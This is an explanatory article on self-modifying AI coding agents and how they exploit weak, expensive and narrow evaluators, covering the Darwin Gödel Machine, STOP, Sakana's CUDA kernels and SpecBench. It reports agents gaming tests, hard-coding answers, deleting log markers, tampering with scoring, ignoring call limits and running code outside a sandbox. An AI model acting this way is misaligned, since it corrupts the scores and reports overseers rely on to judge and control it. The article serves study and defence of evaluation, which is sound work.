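# How self-modifying AI agents exploit their evaluators: weak, expensive and narrow metrics

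## Self-modifying agents, evaluators and Goodhart's law

A self-modifying AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that rewrites parts of its own code. In each round of a loop, the agent produces a changed version of itself, a test scores that version, and the score influences which versions produce the next ones. Over many rounds the scores usually rise. Sometimes this is because the agent got better at its work, but it can also be because the test was lenient, one version had a lucky run, or a code change altered how the score was produced. The loop uses only the score, so it doesn't distinguish between these causes.

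For decades, theorists have discussed machines that improve their own design, but working examples are recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counted papers on self-improving AI of all kinds and found that the number rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. It also found that methods in every branch of the field are limited by the quality of the signal used to measure improvement.

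### The scaffold and the model

The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is the code around a language model that makes it an agent. It consists of prompts, tools, memory, and the control flow that decides what happens next. A model that answers a single question becomes an agent when a program lets it run commands, look at the results and continue until a stopping rule applies. Because the scaffold consists of ordinary files, a person can read and edit it, and so can an agent that has tools for editing files. The agents discussed here don't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine the model's own behaviour.

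Mender is an invented agent that fixes bugs in open-source software. It receives a bug report and a copy of the project, and returns a patch, a set of edits to the code. Its first scaffold has a short prompt, a tool for running shell commands, and an editing tool that can only overwrite whole files. When Mender is set to work on its own code, it can write a tool that replaces a single passage, or a routine that tries three patches and submits the best. Such changes improve the model's tools and procedure without changing the model itself.

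Such changes can greatly improve performance. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved only the scaffold and raised one fairly small model's score from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.

### From proof to testing

A predecessor of these systems used proofs instead of tests. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that acts in its environment and also searches for ways to rewrite its own code. It carries out a rewrite only if it finds a proof that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of waiting for a better rewrite, so the proof must show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber used this to prove that accepted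 rewrites are globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Proving that Mender would benefit from a finer editing tool would require axioms describing how a language model behaves with that tool, and nobody has such axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proof with experimental evidence. Its system, the DGM, makes a change and then checks on a benchmark whether it helped. This made self-modification practical, but it also made the system rely entirely on the benchmark to identify improvements.

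### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM starts from one simple coding agent, much like the first Mender, and produces one new version per iteration for 80 iterations. It stores all usable versions in an archive. A version's lineage is its chain of ancestors. An iteration works as follows, with Mender in place of the DGM's agent.

The loop first picks a parent from the archive, at random but with unequal odds. A version with score $\alpha_i$ (the share of tasks solved) and $n_i$ children that can still edit code gets the weight

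$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Say Mender-7 fixes 50% of its bugs and already has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. Mender-12 fixes only 40% but has no children, which gives it about 0.27. The weaker version is more than twice as likely to become the parent, because the formula favours lines that the search has barely explored.

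A separate language model (OpenAI's o1 in the original experiments) then diagnoses a task that the parent failed. It reads the task's log, the parent's code, the patch the parent submitted, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. The parent never sees those tests while it works on a task. The diagnosing model must propose one improvement that would help on any software project and write it as a feature request. For Mender, it might request a command that replaces a single passage, because the current editing tool overwrites entire files.

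The parent treats the request like any other programming job, except that it edits a copy of its own code, and the edited copy becomes the child.

The loop then tests the child. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, every child first gets ten tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 200.

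Finally, the loop stores the child if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. The score matters later, when it affects a version's odds of becoming a parent and the choice of the best version at the end. Mediocre versions are worth keeping because they can lead to better ones. The lineage of the final winner on SWE-bench includes two dips, where a child scored below its parent and its descendants later overtook all other versions. When Zhang and colleagues always branched from the current best version, the final score was 39.7% instead of 50.0%. When they kept no archive and built only on the latest working version, it was 23.0%.

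With the full loop, the agent's SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and its Polyglot score more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Part of the gain carried over to other models and benchmarks.

The self-modifying agent can change its own prompts, tools and workflow, but the rest of the loop stays as the researchers wrote it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw the handwritten diagnosis step as a limit on progress, so they made it editable in a successor, DGM-Hyperagents.

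| Part of the loop | DGM | DGM-Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Step that turns past results into a proposed change | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Benchmark and scoring | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |

A fixed scoring function can still depend on things the agent controls. In a side experiment with the DGM, one version got a perfect score by deleting the log markers that the scoring function looked for.

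Other successors to the DGM changed different parts of its design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version partly by its descendants' performance, and Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools during a task. Mendel Gödel Machine gives the editing agent logs from several tasks, or from another lineage, whereas the DGM supplies one failure at a time. These methods improve the search, but they still need a measure of which versions are good.

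### Goodhart's law inside the loop

The evaluator is whatever turns an agent's behaviour into the score used for selection. Mender's evaluator is a script that applies the agent's patches to 50 buggy programs, runs each program's tests, and counts the bugs for which all tests pass. This count is the proxy score. Mender's designers, however, want patches that a project's maintainers would be glad to accept, for bugs that nobody has reported yet. Mender's true performance is how well it produces such patches.

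Before anyone selects agents by their scores, an agent's score and the quality it is meant to measure probably go together. Goodhart's law concerns what happens after selection starts. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that this observation covers several different mechanisms, and they distinguish four.

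Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. If the proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus random noise, then selecting for high $M$ also selects for high noise. Suppose 40 versions of Mender are all equally good, each with a 40% chance of fixing any given bug. On a 50-bug test, the best of the 40 will typically score about 55%. If the versions' true abilities instead vary about as much as the noise, and both have bell-shaped distributions, the leader will lose roughly half of its advantage over the average in a second test. The top scorer is still the best bet, but its score probably overstates its ability. Manheim and Garrabrant note that any inexact measure has this effect.

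In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. Suppose three of Mender's 50 bugs have faulty tests that reject any correct fix. A version can raise its score to 94% by correctly fixing the other 47 bugs. To score higher, it must write incorrect patches that pass the faulty tests, so a version that scores 100% is probably worse than one that scores 94%.

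Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. For example, the scoring script might read a results file that Mender's own test-running tool writes. If a child changes the tool to skip slow tests, more bugs count as fixed even though the programs are as broken as before.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with a goal of its own. Suppose the language model inside Mender acquired a goal of finishing tasks quickly during its training. If it can read the scoring script, it can write the least code that will pass. Selecting versions by score then favours those that are best at doing as little as possible, so the designers' selection process serves a goal they didn't choose.

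Whether a case is causal or adversarial Goodhart depends on who acts. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher who changes grades is a case of causal Goodhart if the teacher sets the policy, and of adversarial Goodhart if the teacher works under someone else's policy. This distinction is harder to apply to a self-modifying loop, because a child agent is both a product of the designers' search and an actor inside it. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* classifies cases by mechanism instead. It treats exploiting a badly chosen objective as extremal and tampering with the measurement as causal, while adversarial effects can appear wherever there is a gap to exploit. It also associates the regressional and extremal variants with selection (choosing among finished candidates) and the causal variant with control (acting on the world). The DGM involves both selection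 and control, since it chooses among finished agents and each agent acts on files and logs while it runs. A remedy aimed at one mechanism can therefore leave the others untouched.

### Weak, expensive and narrow evaluators

How far the proxy drifts from the goal depends on the evaluator's faults.

A weak evaluator gives high scores to bad work. In one of Mender's bug reports, a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the accompanying test checks only that the program no longer crashes. A patch that silently turns every unreadable date into 1 January will pass the test.

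An expensive evaluator takes so much money or time per use that the loop can run it only rarely or on few tasks. Two experienced maintainers reviewing each patch would judge Mender far more strictly, but with 80 versions and 50 patches each, they would have 4,000 patches to read. Automatic tests can be expensive too. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one pass through 60 SWE-bench tasks at about $350, against $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model. Expense does harm indirectly, by forcing designers to rely on small samples or cheaper stand-ins, rather than by making any single mark wrong.

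A narrow evaluator gives correct results but tests only part of what matters. If all 50 of Mender's bugs come from Python web software, its marks can all be correct and still reveal little about how well it fixes bugs in a C++ game engine, or whether its patches make programs slower. Real experiments can be similarly narrow. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks in the DGM experiment came from two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation generator Sphinx.

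A test suite can be weak, narrow or both. People easily confuse the two flaws because both produce agents that disappoint in use, but checking individual results distinguishes them. If a patch passed and the bug is still there, the evaluator is weak. If every passing patch fixes its bug but the agent still fails on other tasks, the evaluator is narrow.

### Luck, overfitting, gaming and tampering

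Suppose Mender-31 scores 60% and its designers later work out that it properly fixes 45% of comparable bugs. We can sort the possible explanations by what would have to change for the score to be right.

| Explanation | What would have to change | How Mender-31 got its 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The draw: run it again on the same bugs | It passed several bugs that it fixes only one time in three |
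| Overfitting | The tasks: use new bugs of the same kind | Its prompt has filled up with habits that suit the projects used for selection |
| Gaming | The check: judge the same patches more strictly | It silences crashes without repairing their causes |
| Tampering | The measurement: restore the original scoring code and its inputs | Its test-running tool skips slow tests |

Gaming, also called "reward hacking" or "objective hacking", means raising the proxy score without making the improvement the score is meant to show. Tampering is gaming in which the agent changes the measurement itself. It has its own row because a stricter check does not prevent it. Neither term implies intent. For example, a version of the agent may skip slow tests because an earlier request was for faster runs.

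Some cases are hard to classify. The DGM's diagnosing model reads the private tests, so in principle it could pass their contents on, and the child could carry hard-coded answers. That would be gaming, since testing the same bug with different inputs would expose it. A milder leak, in which proposals only drift towards what those particular tests reward, would look like overfitting. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and reported no sign of memorised or hard-coded answers.

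An agent that reads an answer key games the evaluator without tampering with it. The scoring code is intact and the answers match, so the fix is to change what the agent can access. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build machine-learning models, makes a similar distinction. It classifies access to test data during training as leakage, and any proposed or applied edit that alters how the reported result is computed or presented as evaluator tampering. It also compares the reported result with a separate trusted one, and a gap between them is evidence of tampering that doesn't require guessing the agent's motives.

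Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, likewise judge a change by comparing the code before and after it, without considering what the model intended or whether the version benefited. They distinguish five places where a loop can go wrong: running a version, evaluating its output, selecting among versions, recording results, and passing material on to later rounds. If Mender had access to all five, it could leave the hardest bugs out of a run, count a timeout as a pass, break ties in its own favour, overwrite the saved accuracy with 1.0, or pass only its successful logs to the next generation. Their category includes score tampering, but also edits that reach files the agent has no permission to use or that attach a result to the wrong version.

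The four explanations call for different remedies. Rerunning Mender-31 on the same 50 bugs reveals luck but not overfitting. Testing it on new bugs reveals overfitting, but a check that accepts silenced crashes will accept them there too. Human reviewers who read the patches will notice the silenced crashes, but their verdict has no effect if the loop still reads its scores from a file that Mender writes.

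## Weak evaluators: checks that accept bad work

An automatic check examines part of a piece of work but scores the whole, so work with faults outside that part can pass. NIST, the US standards institute, writes that scoring functions must "capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming". Many checks capture that intent on ordinary work but fail to resist gaming once a search loop has tried thousands of candidates and kept the top scorers.

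### How bad work passes

Tests often cover too few inputs. The test for Mender's calendar bug tries one date, so a patch that handles only that date will pass. The crudest exploit is to store the expected answers and look them up. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, deliberately makes it easy for agents to hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, explicitly gamed the tests.

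Checks that time code also have weaknesses, and the best-documented ones involve GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks, gives an agent an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The agent writes a replacement kernel, and the benchmark checks that it produces the same numbers and measures how much faster it runs. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists ways models have got round these checks. Some called a ready-made library routine instead of writing a kernel. Others wrote a real kernel but never called it, and ran something simpler.

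A language model judge reads the work instead of running it, so presentation can affect the mark. Suppose two versions of Mender submit the same faulty patch, but one adds tidy comments and a confident account of the cause. If the judge marks that one higher, the loop will favour versions whose prompts ask for persuasive write-ups, and a self-modifying agent can add that request to its prompt in one line.

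### An accuracy of over 1,000%

One of the first self-modifying scaffolds ran into a weak evaluator by accident. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program they called an improver. It takes a solution to some task, asks a language model for better ones, and returns whichever scores highest. Since the improver is itself a program, STOP hands it its own code to improve:

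$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model, and $\hat{u}$ is the improver's score, the average score of its solutions to a set of practice tasks.

One practice task used strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. A solution has to predict the labels of new strings. The scoring code counted the predictions that matched the true labels and divided by the number of test strings. Some of the rewritten code returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the numerical library NumPy did not raise an error. If the predictions form a column and the labels form a row, for example, NumPy compares every prediction with every label. With 100 test strings, that makes 10,000 comparisons. Random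 guesses would match in about half of them, and dividing 5,000 matches by 100 strings gives an accuracy of 5,000%. Zelikman and colleagues saw a figure of over 1,000%.

The scoring line had not been altered, and the code that exploited it did not have to be any good at solving the puzzle. The flaw was easy to notice because it produced an accuracy above 100%, which is impossible, but a flaw that raised accuracy from 60% to 68% would have looked like progress.

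In the same experiments, the improvers had limits on how often they could call the language model and the scoring function. The researchers did not strictly enforce these limits, but most of the generated programs kept to them at first. Programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop selected those programs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's graphics processors. The system evolves kernels and does not modify its own scaffold, but it searches with an archive, like the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that it matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. They reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations, including multiplication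 by a diagonal matrix. They had also checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported within days that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had got past the correctness check. Sakana confirmed it. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the site Hackster, quotes the company's statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab describes an exploit of this general kind, in which a kernel does nothing and so runs very fast. The evaluation code reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference answer, so it compares the reference answer with itself.

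Fixing the memory flaw did not make the scores trustworthy. Seven months later, a Sakana team published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which they tested a newer kernel-writing system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they removed tasks with known defects, such as outputs that barely change with the input or a needlessly slow PyTorch baseline.

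Two of their examples show how a kernel can give correct answers and still earn a meaningless score. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row of the other matrix, but the PyTorch baseline does not use this shortcut. A kernel that used it ran 51 times faster, but a programmer could have taken the same shortcut without writing a kernel. The task in the other example ends with softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The list in this task has a single entry, so its share is always 1 and every input has the same correct output. One kernel wrote that constant, skipped the slow convolution that comes before the softmax, and ran 124 times faster than PyTorch.

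Robust-kbench, a new benchmark from Lange and colleagues at Sakana, varies the inputs and starting values and times each kernel in several ways. The team also tuned language models to spot faulty kernels before the hardware tests. On small sets with equal numbers of good and bad kernels, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, these verifiers were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical correctness. The team used them to save hardware time, and they are useful for that, but with this many errors they would be weak evaluators if the loop relied on them alone.

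The original archive still needs cleaning. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, it used Sakana's fastest "correct" kernel that passed a review, which rejected kernels that gamed the task or only called PyTorch.

### How often the score misleads

Case histories don't show how common the problem is. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, set out to measure how often it occurs. The researchers, at the company Weco AI, later reprinted the full paper as an appendix to a larger study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). As at Sakana, the agents rewrote code for a task but didn't change their own scaffolds. They share with self-modifying agents the loop of proposing, scoring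 and selecting changes.

In the workshop study, an agent saw only a public score while it worked, and the researchers then measured the result with a private test closer to real use. For 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speed-up of the kernel on its own, and the private test measured how fast complete models trained with the kernel built in. A run counted as reward hacking if the public speed-up was above 1.0 while the private one was 1.0 or less, or if the private test failed altogether. The study also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, which asks for programs that find good solutions to scheduling, packing and graph problems. For these, the public score came from a limited set of problem instances and the private score from the full hidden set.

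The experiment used three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Each ran for 100 steps, proposing edits, running the public evaluation and using tree search to choose which edits to build on. Five configurations, with three trials of each, gave 1,935 runs on KernelBench and 450 on ALE-Bench.

The public score improved without a real gain in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. In the basic configuration, the KernelBench rate for the three models ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, though GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest average difference between public and private improvement.

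These rates include every case where the public score was misleading, even if the agent exploited no flaw. Speeding up a kernel by switching off calculations needed for training is plainly gaming. But if a kernel really runs twice as fast and its operation takes up 2% of training time, training speeds up by only about 1%. Measurement noise can hide that gain, so the run may be counted as reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, a program that does well only on the public instances does so through overfitting or luck.

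The problem grew as the search went on. On KernelBench, the reported figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues describe this figure as the percentage of reward hacking in the abstract, but as the gap between success on the proxy task and success on the real one in the body. The second description fits better with the overall rate of 73.8%, well above 57.8%. Under either definition, the later steps raised the public score much more often than they produced anything useful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and that the search then increasingly selects exploits.

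Improving an agent is different from letting one agent search for longer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used the same design for a subset of KernelBench and found that reward hacking declined across successive generations of self-improved agents. The loop had selected these agents on other kinds of task. The paper could not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

### Asking the agent to check itself

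The other four configurations in the workshop study tested a simple remedy called retrospection. The model sees the history of its search, with the code changes and scores, and has to assess whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it reports that it is, that warning goes into its later prompts. In three configurations, retrospection had a fixed chance of happening after each step. In the fourth, it happened whenever the public score reached a new best.

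| When retrospection happens | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| At each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, two configurations cut the rate by 17 to 19 points. Each result there comes from 387 runs, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it is unclear why a 15% probability should work when 10% and 20% do nothing. Someone choosing the setting in advance could easily have picked a useless one. Retrospection at each new best was the most effective setting on KernelBench but the worst on ALE-Bench. ALE-Bench's ten problems are too few to say much about the smaller differences there, but the results show no sign of a dependable benefit.

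Retrospection also does not change how candidates are selected. It adds no tests and does not alter the public score, so a candidate the model has just flagged as an exploit can still be selected if it scores highest.

### Long coding tasks

Kernels are short programs. SpecBench applies the same idea to 30 much larger jobs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. Hidden tests then combine those features. For a database, the visible tests try selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is the difference in pass rates:

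$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Because both sets judge the same program against the same specification, a gap means that the visible tests are weak.

Across about 2,000 runs, nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. The gaps grew with task size. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

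In one run, Codex worked on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Early in the search, it wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and emitted code that printed the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Both versions were available to the search method, and its rule required it to select the table.

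Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately, and the features could not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that a join had brought in. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though they note that it involves no deliberate exploit. Part of the gap between visible and hidden test scores is unfinished work. They found larger gaps in weaker models, but those models may fail more of the harder tests without cheating more.

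Human supervision did not remove the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed GCC's entire "torture" suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

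Writing more tests can help, but not on every task. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly moved on several other tasks. Extra tests seem to help when an agent could do the work but had no signal that it was needed.

### Why more search finds more flaws

An exploit can be very rare and still turn up. If each candidate has a chance $p$ of hitting one, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does is

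$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each version of Mender has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a change that fools the scoring. The chance that at least one version does so is 7.7% after 80 versions (the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run), 63% after 1,000, and 99.3% after 5,000. If a single patch can contain the exploit, every patch counts as an attempt, so 80 versions working on 60 bugs each make 4,800 attempts.

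STOP measured how often one kind of rare behaviour occurs. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the improver 10,000 times. The code included an instruction to run everything inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, but in 0.42% of the rewrites the new code ran something outside it. A reviewer who read 50 rewrites would probably see none of these. At that rate, a loop has a 29% chance of producing at least one in 80 tries and a 98.5% chance in 1,000. Adding a warning did not help. The rate with it was 0.46%, a difference well within chance.

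The formula gives a rough sense of scale rather than a forecast, because it assumes that candidates are independent and equally likely to hit the flaw. Neither assumption holds in a self-modifying loop. Each version inherits most of its code, so 1,000 versions explore less than 1,000 fresh attempts would. But a model that reads test logs or scoring code can work towards a flaw rather than find it by chance.

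More search also finds more real improvements, so whether real or fake ones win depends on how much each adds to the score. Real gains tend to get harder to find because a kernel can run only so fast on a given chip. A kernel that skips the work can beat that limit many times over, so a single fake can outscore any number of real improvements. In Sakana's follow-up, the fake speed-ups were 50 to 120 times, compared with an average of 1.49 times on sound tasks.

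### When extreme scores say nothing about value

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when selection for a high score stops improving the thing it is meant to measure. Their main subject is training language models with human feedback, but part of the mathematics covers any process that keeps whatever scores above a threshold. Write the score as

$$U = V + X$$

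where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and suppose for now that the two are independent.

If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, a candidate with score $u$ has an expected value of

$$E[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the standard deviations of value and error. If these are equal, this is the earlier case of the leader that loses half its advantage in a second test. Even so, a higher score always means a higher expected value.

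Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so that enormous values are rare but not absurdly so. Incomes and stock-market returns are familiar examples. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

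$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V]$$

As the threshold $t$ rises, the average value of the candidates that pass it approaches that of candidates picked at random. A very high score requires either an exceptional value or an exceptional error, and the exceptional error is far more common. They also proved that if the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected candidates grows without bound as $t$ rises.

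In a made-up example, the true value of Mender's versions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each version's score equals its true value, except that one version in 1,000 has found an exploit that adds 50 points.

| Minimum score to be selected | Share of selected versions using the exploit | Average true value of selected versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
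| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.001 |

Up to a point, stricter selection gives better versions. Beyond it, honest versions become rarer than the exploit, and the selected group is hardly better than the average of the whole population. (Strictly, an error that never exceeds 50 isn't heavy-tailed, and for thresholds well above 50 true value would count again. With a real heavy tail there is always a larger error to be found.)

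How much an exploit can gain depends on whether the score has an upper limit. Speed-up ratios have none, and STOP's "accuracy" turned out to have none either. A proper pass rate stops at 100%, so no single exploit can add more than the points still missing. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. Ordinary losses are still possible, as in the C compiler example, where the lookup table won by 44 points on a 100-point scale.

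The results about selection above a threshold also assume that value and error are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. Even a mild failure can undo the reassuring result. In their counterexample, value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the score is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from the average. The candidates in between have a normally distributed error, centred on zero, with a larger spread than the value. Neither value nor error is heavy-tailed, and the score is right on average at every level of value. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from this middle group, from candidates with large errors, so the expected value of the selected candidates stops rising as the threshold increases. The paper gives the limit as 0. The correct limit is 1, because candidates at the top of the middle group need the smallest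 errors to reach a high score, but the argument still holds because the expected value levels off either way.

In a loop like Mender's, the evaluator's errors can depend on true value because exploits can replace real work. A version that skips slow tests scores higher partly because it no longer fixes the problems those tests would have caught. Selection can then push true value below the starting average, which independent errors could not do in the limit. The opposite dependence is also possible, if more capable versions do better work and need shortcuts less.

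There is some evidence that dependence between errors and true quality does harm even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the learned judges used in training with human feedback, and found scores consistent with light tails. But earlier work had found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

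## Expensive evaluators: small samples and cheap substitutes

More tasks, longer runs or expert reviewers would strengthen many weak tests, but the expense would recur with every new version in a self-modifying loop. The two usual ways to save money are to use a small sample, which adds noise to the scores, and to use a cheap substitute, which adds a bias that favours the same kinds of change however often the loop repeats the test.

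### What one run costs

Zhang and colleagues estimate that one run of the DGM on SWE-bench costs about $22,000, and report that it takes about two weeks. Two simplified versions of the system, one without self-improving agents and one without an archive, cost about $10,000 each. One likely reason is that fewer of their agents could still edit code (32.5%, against 51.3% in the full system), so fewer went on to the longer tests.

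Testing probably accounts for most of the bill. Sixty tasks cost $350, or nearly $6 each. The DGM uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked for solvability. Running all 500 would cost about $2,900 per version, or more than $230,000 for 80 versions.

The DGM avoids most of this expense with its staged tests.

| Stage | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 tasks for every new version | 10 tasks for every new version |
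| Second | 50 more if the version can still edit code | 50 more if it solves over 40% of the first 10 |
| Third | 140 more if it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two | None |

With about 41 of the 80 versions reaching the second stage on SWE-bench, the first two stages would cost roughly $17,000 at the same price per task. Each version that reached the third stage would add about $800. Zhang and colleagues describe the 40% threshold as a heuristic based on the noise in preliminary runs.

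Slow tests limit a search even when there is enough money to run them. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build machine-learning models, a task in which one experiment can take hours. On the most demanding tasks, an agent that waits for each result before trying its next idea tests only about 1 to 20 candidates a day.

### The winner's curse

Selecting for high scores also selects for luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Economists have an older name for it, the winner's curse, because in an auction where nobody knows what an item is worth, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated it most. We can calculate the size of this effect in a loop like Mender's.

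Suppose $K$ versions of an agent all have the same true success rate $p$, and each attempts $n$ tasks. A version's score is $p$ plus an error. The error averages zero and has a standard deviation, or standard error, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Each score is therefore right on average. The highest score, however, belongs to the version with the largest error, so its expected value is

$$E[\text{best score}] \approx p + \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

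where $\kappa_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80.

If 80 versions of Mender each fix 40% of bugs and are tested on 60 tasks, the standard error of each score is 6.3 points. The highest of 80 scores is expected to be about 2.43 standard errors above the average, or about 15 points. The top score will therefore be around 55%, although that version is no better than the others. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 points and the excess about 8. Halving the excess takes four times as many tasks. The number of versions matters much less, since with 41 versions instead of 80, the excess on 60 tasks would still be about 14 points.

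Real differences between versions reduce the problem without removing it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a more general result. If true abilities are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the errors are independent with standard deviation $e$, the winner's score is too high by

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

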